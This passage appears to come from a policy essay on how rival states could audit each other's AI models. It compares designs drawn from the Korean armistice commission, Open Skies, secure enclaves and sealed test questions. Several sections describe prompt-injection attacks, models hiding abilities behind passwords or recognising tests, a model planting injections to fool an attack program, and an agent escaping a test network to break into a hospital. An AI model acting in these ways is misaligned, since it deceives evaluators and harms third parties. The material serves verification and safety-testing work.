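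An inspection of an airfield at Uiju, near the Chinese border, went wrong in most of these ways. In October 1953 the UN Command said that North Korea had smuggled fighter aircraft there in crates. The Czechoslovak and Polish members delayed the inspection. Jonsson (2006), in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC*, writes that the team eventually found no crates, while the British government said it saw many new combat aircraft. North Korea claimed the aircraft had been there since before the armistice but would not produce their logs. The Czechoslovaks proposed a joint report accepting the North's explanation, the Swedes and Swiss refused to sign, and the commission sent no report.

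Routine inspections in the North were not much better. At the railway town of Manpo, inspectors had to give two hours' notice and could not see original documents. They checked about four trains a week, and the contents always matched the North Korean declarations exactly. Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, described about 30 people touring a railway station and finding many boxes of apples. By the end of February 1954, the UN Command had reported bringing 2,434 combat aircraft into Korea, while the other side had reported none.

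The southern side obstructed the commission too. In April 1954 it stopped showing inspectors original documents. Around the end of that year, South Korea's police chief urged the Czechoslovak and Polish members to leave, saying he could not guarantee their safety. American officials believed both delegations were spying.

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending inspections in the South, and the commission withdrew its teams from both halves of the country in June. The member governments of the UN Command blamed the North for bringing in unreported reinforcements and frustrating the commission, according to Hansard (1956). Jonsson adds that the UN commander had proposed in January 1955 to abolish the commission, and that the South Korean scholar Kim Bo-Young argues the suspension was meant to prepare the way for modern weapons, including missiles that could carry nuclear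 warheads. In June 1957 the UN Command also suspended the ban on new weapons.

Suppose States A and B each nominated two countries to test State A's model. State B's experts would have no official access to the model, although State B's nominees would probably tell them a good deal about it. When the panel managed to agree, its reports might be very believable, because State B's friends would have to sign any clean report and State A's friends would have to sign any report of a flaw.

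A deadlock, in which one side's nominees refuse to sign, would be harder to interpret. Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw, the panel's testers find 240 of those flaws, and State A's nominees refuse to sign in 180 of the 240 cases. If State B's nominees sign every clean report, every deadlock means that the testers found a flaw, so State A gains little by obstructing. But if State B's nominees are hostile and refuse to sign half of the 760 clean reports, there are 560 deadlocks, and only 210 of them involve a flawed model. The chance of a flaw after a deadlock is then about 38 percent, barely above State B's initial estimate of 30 percent, so State A could hide real findings by refusing to sign.

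A fifth member from State C could break ties, if both sides accepted State C. Otherwise, the agreement could let either pair start a test without a vote and publish its own report with the transcripts attached. Both sides would be less comfortable with such a panel, because part of the appeal of an evenly split panel is that each side knows it can block decisions.

### Sharing an aircraft

Under the Open Skies Treaty, which NATO members and former Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1992, both sides watch the same instruments at the same time instead of relying on neutrals. The observing state proposes a route, and officers from the observed state fly along and monitor the sensors. The parties agree on the sensors and their resolution beforehand, as Bucknall and colleagues explain. The two states sign a joint report on the flight and each keep copies of the pictures, which other treaty members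 can buy.

In the equivalent model test, experts from States A and B would sit at one console. State B would choose the subject of the test within agreed limits. A program approved by both states would send the requests, and both would receive identical results. State A could limit the number of requests or the detail in the replies, much as the treaty limits how sharp photographs can be. If State C also received a copy of the results, it would be hard for State B to exaggerate them or for State A to deny them.

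A secure enclave is the natural instrument, because it would keep each side's secrets from the other. But Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. They also suggest that a mutually trusted AI system might carry out evaluations. Such a system could revise its attacks without human help, which would ease the worst limitation of agreed instruments. The two states would still have to find one they both trusted. State A might offer its own, as a host can offer its own aircraft under Open Skies, but State B would wonder whether the system had learned to overlook certain flaws.

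Until that works, agreed instruments will mostly detect the failures that both sides have agreed to look for. A fixed set of requests reveals only failures that somebody anticipated, unlike an aerial camera, which records a tank whether or not anyone expected it. State A would also have studied the program.

Bucknall and colleagues mention a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes, which shows that governments can evaluate models together. Those two countries are close allies, however. The United States and Russia were rivals within the Open Skies treaty, and both left it. The United States withdrew in 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over some areas, and Russia withdrew the following year.

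The four designs can be roughly judged on the same standards as before, assuming that State A has a closed, advanced model and that its relations with State B are as poor as those between Washington and Beijing today.

| Design | Detection | Credibility | Leakage | Acceptability to State A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed inspection, as in ABACC | High | High for State B, lower for others unless a neutral also reports | High | Low |
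| Neutral team with State B's observer | Medium | Fairly high for most readers, if the observer sees the test | Low to medium | Medium |
| Panel that both sides nominate | Low to medium | High when the panel agrees | Medium | High if State A's nominees have a veto |
| Joint test with agreed instruments | Low for unexpected flaws | High for the questions asked | Low if the enclave is secure | Fairly high |

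### A rival's leaks and a neutral's effort

Critics can object that a mixed team may reveal about as much to the rival as a team of the rival's own experts, yet search only about as well as a neutral team. Suppose nine auditors from neutral State C work with one expert from rival State B. If she can read all of the model's replies, State B may learn nearly as much as if it had supplied the whole team. But the nine auditors would choose most of the attacks, so the search would depend mainly on their skill and motivation.

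State B's expert might add little to a team of State C's auditors. Suppose again that the auditors succeed once in 1,000 tries and she succeeds once in 500, and that State A allows 2,000 independent tries. The auditors alone would have an 86 percent chance of finding the flaw. If she took over 200 of the tries, the chance would rise only to 89 percent. She would add much more if only State B knew to look for the flaw. If the auditors had no chance of finding it and she succeeded once in 100 tries, her 200 tries would raise the team's chance from zero to 87 percent.

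The team's commander, who should come from neither state, could assign State B's expert to spend her 200 tries on the danger that State B knows best and let her see only the replies to her own requests. State B would get its specialist search, and State A would expose only a tenth of the transcripts to her. However, she could not follow up the auditors' promising leads, and State A might still learn from her requests what State B fears.

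Command rules have little effect if a team member takes instructions from home. UNSCOM's seconded staff formally served the UN, but some also served their governments. In Korea, the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations had 300 people each, compared with 75 Swedes and 96 Swiss, partly because they ran their own supplies and communications. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the observer a right to call her embassy because her government wants to know at once if the host is cheating. In a model test, an observer could use such calls to send home a working attack and to receive instructions to drop a line of inquiry.

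A compromise would let the tester send one of three fixed messages a day: the test is going normally, State A is blocking access, or she wants to leave. Over four weeks, those choices could carry about 44 bits of information, enough to smuggle out a ten-digit code but far too little for a paragraph-long attack. She would work in a secure building without a telephone, and the commander would keep the transcripts. Being cut off from her colleagues would probably make her somewhat worse at testing, and some good testers would refuse to live that way for a month.

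State B's scientist would go home with whatever she remembered. The agreement could keep her in the building for a fixed period after the test, say three weeks, while State A repaired the flaws the team had reported. An attack she had memorised would then be much less useful. State A would have to accept that some repairs take longer, since State B is unlikely to let it hold a scientist until they are finished. The wait also would not stop her from taking home any methods she had learned from State A's engineers.

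## Neutral auditors running attacks that the rival designs

State B could also keep its scientist at home and send only her questions. Neutral auditors from State C would put them to State A's model and report how it performed. State B would still choose what to test, including dangers that only it knows about, but none of its people would see the model's replies or meet State A's engineers. Dong Ting wants the two sides to design tests jointly. A test with secret questions is hardly a joint design, though the governments could still agree on the list of dangers and on what counts as a failure.

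### Sealed questions and a fixed model

Suppose State B wants to know whether State A's model helps people make pathogens, and State A agrees to 1,000 tests with the filters off. Each test is a request, or a short script of requests, with a rule for marking the reply. State B encrypts the set and gives the auditors and State A a digital fingerprint of it. Nobody can recover the questions from the fingerprint. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this a cryptographic commitment in *Verification for International AI Governance*. It stops State B from swapping in other questions after seeing the results.

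State A could guess the wording of a short question, compute the fingerprint of its guess and look for a match, so State B should attach a long random string to each test before fingerprinting it. State B should also fingerprint each test separately, so that in a dispute it can reveal one test, prove that it was in the original set, and keep the other 999 secret.

On the same day, State A fixes the model version by depositing a fingerprint of the weights, the code that runs them and any standing instructions the model receives. The auditors check that the questions and the model they were sent match the two fingerprints.

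This doesn't yet show that State A deploys the model it submitted. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the chips serving the public compute the deployed model's fingerprint and sign it with a private key, so an inspector can compare it with the submitted model's fingerprint. If State A won't use such chips, the auditors can repeat some of the tests on the public service and see whether the model performs about as well. Developers often modify a model between an outside test and its release. A secure log of every change could show that the released version differs only slightly from the tested one. None of these checks would catch a model that hides an ability until someone types a password, because the tested and deployed files would be identical.

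The auditors run each test, several times if the replies vary, and send both governments the agreed summary at the same time. The agreement also has to specify whether the auditors keep or destroy the replies. Keeping them lets State A contest a failure and lets others check it, but leaves the auditors holding a collection of dangerous answers that someone could steal.

Harack and colleagues describe locking data with two keys, one from each state, so that neither can open it alone. The auditors could lock the replies this way for, say, 90 days and then delete them. If State A disputed a failure, both states would hand over their keys for that one reply, and a biologist from State C would read it. A state that withheld its key would lose the dispute.

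### State B has secrets too

Outside testers usually send their requests through the developer's own servers, where the developer can read them. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that current methods neglect the testers' need for secrecy. They define the problem with sets. Applied to the two states, let P(A) be what State A wants to hide from State B, and R(B) what State B requires from State A. Define P(B) and R(A) in the same way with the states reversed. The two states have a mutual privacy problem if both pairs overlap:

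P(A) ∩ R(B) ≠ ∅ and P(B) ∩ R(A) ≠ ∅.

The first overlap arises because State A wants to hide its weights and State B would like to examine them. The second arises even though State A has no particular need to read State B's questions. State A wants assurance that the testers are keeping to the agreed limits, and the simplest way to get it is to watch them work.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised official tests from clues such as steering wheel position and engine running time, and weakened the emission controls when it detected no test. State A would have an easier job, because it knows when a test is taking place and controls the system. Some testers already guard against exposing their questions. ARC-AGI's creators tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld their fully private set, because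 the questions had to pass through the company's service.

Sealing the questions prevents State A's engineers, who know their model best, from improving the test. Anthropic said after one outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. State B probably wouldn't have trusted advice from State A's engineers anyway.

The simplest solution is for State C's auditors to read both states' secrets and keep them confidential. This needs no new technology, but State A has to give up some control, and both states have to trust the auditors. The states might prefer a computer whose contents nobody can read.

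### Inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave encrypts what it holds in memory, so even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. Both states first inspect the program that will run the tests. The chip then signs a statement of exactly which program it has loaded. If the signature is valid, State A sends in its encrypted weights and State B its encrypted questions, and only the summary comes out.

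The enclave has to protect the data at every step. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists encrypting requests before they enter, protecting the weights in the AI chip's own memory, isolating the work from the host computer, and keeping the output encrypted until it reaches the right people.

*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a pilot this November that used the technique to put part of a private set of safety questions, the AILuminate benchmark, to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The pilot used an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud and aimed to hide the questions from Google, and the weights and the code that ran them from the evaluators. The participants believe nobody had done this before with one organisation's proprietary model and another's closed benchmark. According to Bucknall and colleagues, a 2024 demonstration had to show the evaluators the model's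 architecture. Singapore's AI safety institute took part in the new pilot, so one plausible neutral auditor already has some experience with the technique.

Unlike State A and State B, however, the pilot's participants were cooperating. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, points out that users still have to trust the cloud provider to protect the hardware from physical attack. In the pilot, the provider was also the model's owner. State B would be unwise to leave its secret questions on State A's machines if it had to trust State A to protect the hardware.

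Scher and Thiergart note that NVIDIA did not design its enclaves to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips have not had enough real-world testing for anyone to be confident in their security. Harack and colleagues go further and assume that a great power with unrestricted access to any chip could defeat its protections. They also cite work showing that measurements of a busy chip, taken 1,000 times a second, can reveal data even when the enclave is working.

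Model size is a further difficulty. Scher and Thiergart report that in 2024 NVIDIA's enclaves worked on only one chip at a time. The two-trillion-weight model in the earlier example needed 16. Harack and colleagues expected NVIDIA's next chips to encrypt more of the traffic between chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that auditors may learn too little from one chip's trusted output when a model runs on many.

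Both states also have to trust whoever made the chips. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. If the United States hosted the model and China wrote the questions, China would rely on an American company's hardware to keep them secret. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably get around hardware security features until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart expect a secure replacement to take several years if existing chips have flaws that nobody can repair.

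### A data centre with two sets of guards

The two states could reduce these risks by guarding the building. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, preferably in a country aligned with neither side, that both states inspect and monitor. Nothing would go in or out unless both agreed, and each might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every memory device inside. Guards would make it much harder to physically attack the enclave, which would in turn limit what a corrupt guard could read.

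Harack and colleagues calculate that an attacker with a 20 percent chance of defeating one protection and a 5 percent chance of defeating another has a 1 percent chance of defeating both. This assumes that the two protections are independent. A bribed technician who helped install the chips and also managed the cameras would weaken both.

Harack and colleagues say that construction could plausibly start now, but that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They knew of no civilian AI data centre that experts believed could withstand a serious attack by a capable state. State A would still have to send its weights abroad. It might agree to do that for a small or ageing model, but it would be much more reluctant to send its newest one. The two governments could start with a model that State A had already replaced, which would at least show them whether the procedure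 works.

### Counting what comes out

The summary determines how much State B can learn. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a report of pass or fail on each of 1,000 tests carries at most 1,000 bits, equivalent to about 125 characters of ordinary text. If the auditors report only the number of failures, there are 1,001 possible reports, so the summary carries at most about 10 bits (log₂ 1,001).

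| What the auditors return | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Whether failures exceed an agreed threshold | 1 bit |
| The number of failures | About 10 bits |
| The number of failures in each of 20 groups of 50 tests | About 113 bits |
| Pass or fail on every test | 1,000 bits |
| Full replies of 3,000 characters each | About 24 million bits, before compression |

A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 16 trillion bits. If each report carried 1,000 bits, State B would need 16 billion reports to copy the weights. A list of passes and fails would also be nearly useless for distillation, because it contains none of the model's output text.

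However, how much one bit reveals depends on the question. Harack and colleagues imagine a tester who uses a secret question to find out whether the host's model recognises a certain camouflage pattern. The one-bit answer could expose a military weakness. So somebody has to check that State B's pathogen questions are really about pathogens, without showing the questions to State A. Harack and colleagues suggest that people from neutral states might be allowed to see more than the other side could.

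State C's auditors could read a random 100 of the 1,000 questions. If 50 were really about camouflage, the sample would miss them all less than 1 percent of the time, but it would miss a single camouflage question 90 percent of the time. If State A found that unacceptable, the auditors would have to read everything, and State B would have to trust them with all its questions. It would also help if the auditors reported only the total, since one camouflage answer would be hard to pick out among 1,000 results.

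State B could still find the model's answer to the camouflage question by running all 1,000 questions and then running only the other 999. If the model's replies were consistent, the difference between the two totals would reveal the answer. The agreement therefore has to limit how often State B can run nearly identical sets.

### Attacks that cannot learn

This secrecy prevents State B from adapting its questions, because its scientist has to write all 1,000 before she sees any answers.

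Recent research suggests that this is a serious handicap. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that defences that look robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them. The comparison of 12 published defences described earlier found much the same. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. On one small model, the best fixed attack against each defence succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 41.8 percent for the best adaptive attack. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

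These gaps may be larger or smaller in State A's model. Both models in the experiment were small, and the researchers compared the attacks on only 40 cases per model, chosen because they were vulnerable. But some defences that did very well against fixed attacks failed against adaptive ones up to half the time, so a good score on sealed questions could easily mislead State B.

State B can recover some of the loss by practising at home on models that anyone can download and sending the attacks that work best, although an attack tuned to one model often fails on another. It also has less reason than a visiting team to hold back its best attacks, because State A wouldn't see them. If the enclave can be trusted, State B can reuse the attacks next year to see whether the model has improved.

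Suppose, with invented numbers, that State B's experts would have a detection rate of 0.8 when testing in person and that sealed questions reduce it to 0.4. If State B starts at 30 percent and trusts the auditors completely, a clean report leaves it at about 20 percent. That is much worse than the 8 percent after a clean report from its own team, but only slightly worse than the 18 percent if that team held back its best attacks.

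### Feedback in small doses

The auditors could run the tests in rounds and give State B a little information after each. Suppose State B's 1,000 questions cover 20 kinds of attack, with 50 questions for each. Only one kind can work, and it works once in 1,000 tries. The first round has about a 5 percent chance of a success. A second round spread over all 20 kinds raises the total chance to about 10 percent.

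Now suppose that after the first round the auditors tell State B how many replies in each group were refusals, partial answers and full answers. State B notices that one kind of attack draws partial answers, and spends the whole second round on it. The chance of at least one success across both rounds is then about 65 percent. (A real model may give no such hint, or may give misleading ones.)

This report carries more information than the number of failures. Sorting 50 replies into three categories can produce 1,326 different sets of counts, or about 10.4 bits, so 20 groups carry about 207 bits. Five rounds would reveal slightly more than a single full list of passes and fails. That seems a modest amount for State A to disclose, provided the questions really are about pathogens. State A also has to leave the model unchanged between rounds, and the auditors would check the model's fingerprint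 each time.

Even so, numbers are a poor substitute for reading the replies. An experienced red-teamer can work out what to try next from an odd phrase in an otherwise perfect refusal, and no count will include that phrase.

### A program that does the adapting

State B could send an automated attacker instead. The program, probably an AI model itself, would run inside the enclave, read every reply in full and revise its attacks as it went. After 50,000 attempts, it would tell State B only how many had succeeded, without sharing any transcripts.

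The mutually trusted AI system that Scher and Thiergart suggest would work in a similar way, but the two states would build it together. It could fine-tune a model and run repeated experiments with direct access to the weights. Either state would hesitate to let the other's people do this. They write that the system's success depends on making it competent, trustworthy and hard for adversaries to manipulate. If State B builds the program alone, State A has even more reason to worry.

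If the enclave is secure, limiting the size of the report would protect State A. Suppose the rival has secretly written the program to send back details of the model's design. Pass-or-fail results on 1,000 tests could encode 1,000 bits of that information, while a single total between zero and 1,000 could encode at most 10. The running time could also carry information, so the auditors should stop the program after a fixed period, such as 72 hours, regardless of its results.

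State B has its own worries. State A could train its model to put prompt injections in its replies, telling the attack program to give up or to count failures as passes. State B could practise against this but would never know whether it had thought of every trick. It would also be sending a valuable attack program to a building abroad, and the program needs chips to run, perhaps as many as the model under test.

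It is also unclear how well such a program would perform without people. State C's auditors could help by reading the transcripts in the data centre and steering the search. Harack and colleagues consider a similar role for human assessors, who would report only one bit per judgement. They suggest barring assessors from working for any state or leading AI company for some years afterwards. A stricter version, in which assessors live in isolation for years, seems unworkable to them in most cases.

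I expect automated attackers to be most useful for testing dangers that a program can score by itself, such as whether the model's attack code breaks into a mock network. Unfortunately, these tests are also the most likely to go wrong.

### When a test gets out

An agent that can break into a mock network may try to leave it. This is a practical concern because OpenAI agents have hacked real websites, and the AI Security Institute's August report listed 19 unauthorised actions. State C's auditors would deliberately take a greater risk by running a powerful model with its filters off, next to a program built to provoke it.

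An agent tested in a building with no outside connection could not reach a website. Harack and colleagues' scheme cannot by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because the model could send data out or bring it in. Testers would therefore have to supply a copy of everything the agent needs, and the agent may behave differently in a copy. The two governments would also want to monitor their machines remotely, which requires an outside connection. Harack and colleagues leave open how two rivals could monitor a completely disconnected site.

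Suppose an agent escaped and broke into a hospital's computers in a fourth country. State A's model did the damage, State B's program provoked it, and the model ran on State C's computers, so each government could blame the other two. State A might even accuse State B of designing the attack to escape. The agreement should settle beforehand who pays, who can stop the test, and whom to tell in the first hour. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September would be an obvious choice for reporting the escape, if the two sides decide it covers such cases.

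### Checking the auditors

State B still has to trust State C's auditors to run the tests properly, but it can include a simple check. Of the 1,000 tests, 50 could be harmless questions, such as asking for the capital of France, with a rule that marks the right answer as a failure. If the auditors skip the work and report no failures, State B knows they are lying. State B deposits a fingerprint of the number 50 combined with a random string before the tests and reveals both afterwards, so that it can't present the 50 as real failures. This check wouldn't reveal whether a tamer model had been substituted, because that model would also know the capital of France.

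A planted-flaw test checks more. State B trains a hidden flaw into a downloadable model and gives the model to the auditors without telling them what the flaw is or whether there is one. The OPCW tests its laboratories in much the same way, by sending them samples whose contents it knows.

Suppose the auditors find the flaw in 20 models out of 20. If their detection rate is *d*, and each model is an independent trial, the chance of a perfect score is d²⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when

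d = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86.

State B can say with 95 percent confidence that the detection rate is above about 86 percent. If the auditors missed two of the 20, that figure would drop to about 72 percent. They would need a perfect score on 59 models to support a rate above 95 percent.

These figures apply only to flaws of the kind State B planted. If all 20 flaws were secret passwords that unlocked forbidden answers, the result would show little about whether the auditors could recognise bad advice on growing a pathogen. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because somebody had to think of them.

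If the auditors only run State B's sealed questions, the models with planted flaws test the auditors' honesty and care more than their skill. State B can run the questions on one of these models at home, count, for example, 37 failures, and check whether the auditors report about the same number. If the auditors steer an automated attacker or add their own attacks, their score also partly reflects how well they search. State B should also include some models without planted flaws, to check whether the auditors report flaws that aren't there.

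The auditors must not know which models are planted, or they could work honestly on those and cheat on State A's. Both states could submit several models identified only by number, all of roughly the same size, since a much smaller one would be easy to spot. That would multiply the computing bill. To avoid a dispute like the one over BZ after Salisbury, the states should deposit, before the tests begin, a fingerprint of the list showing which numbers are planted. They can then reveal the list if part of the record leaks.
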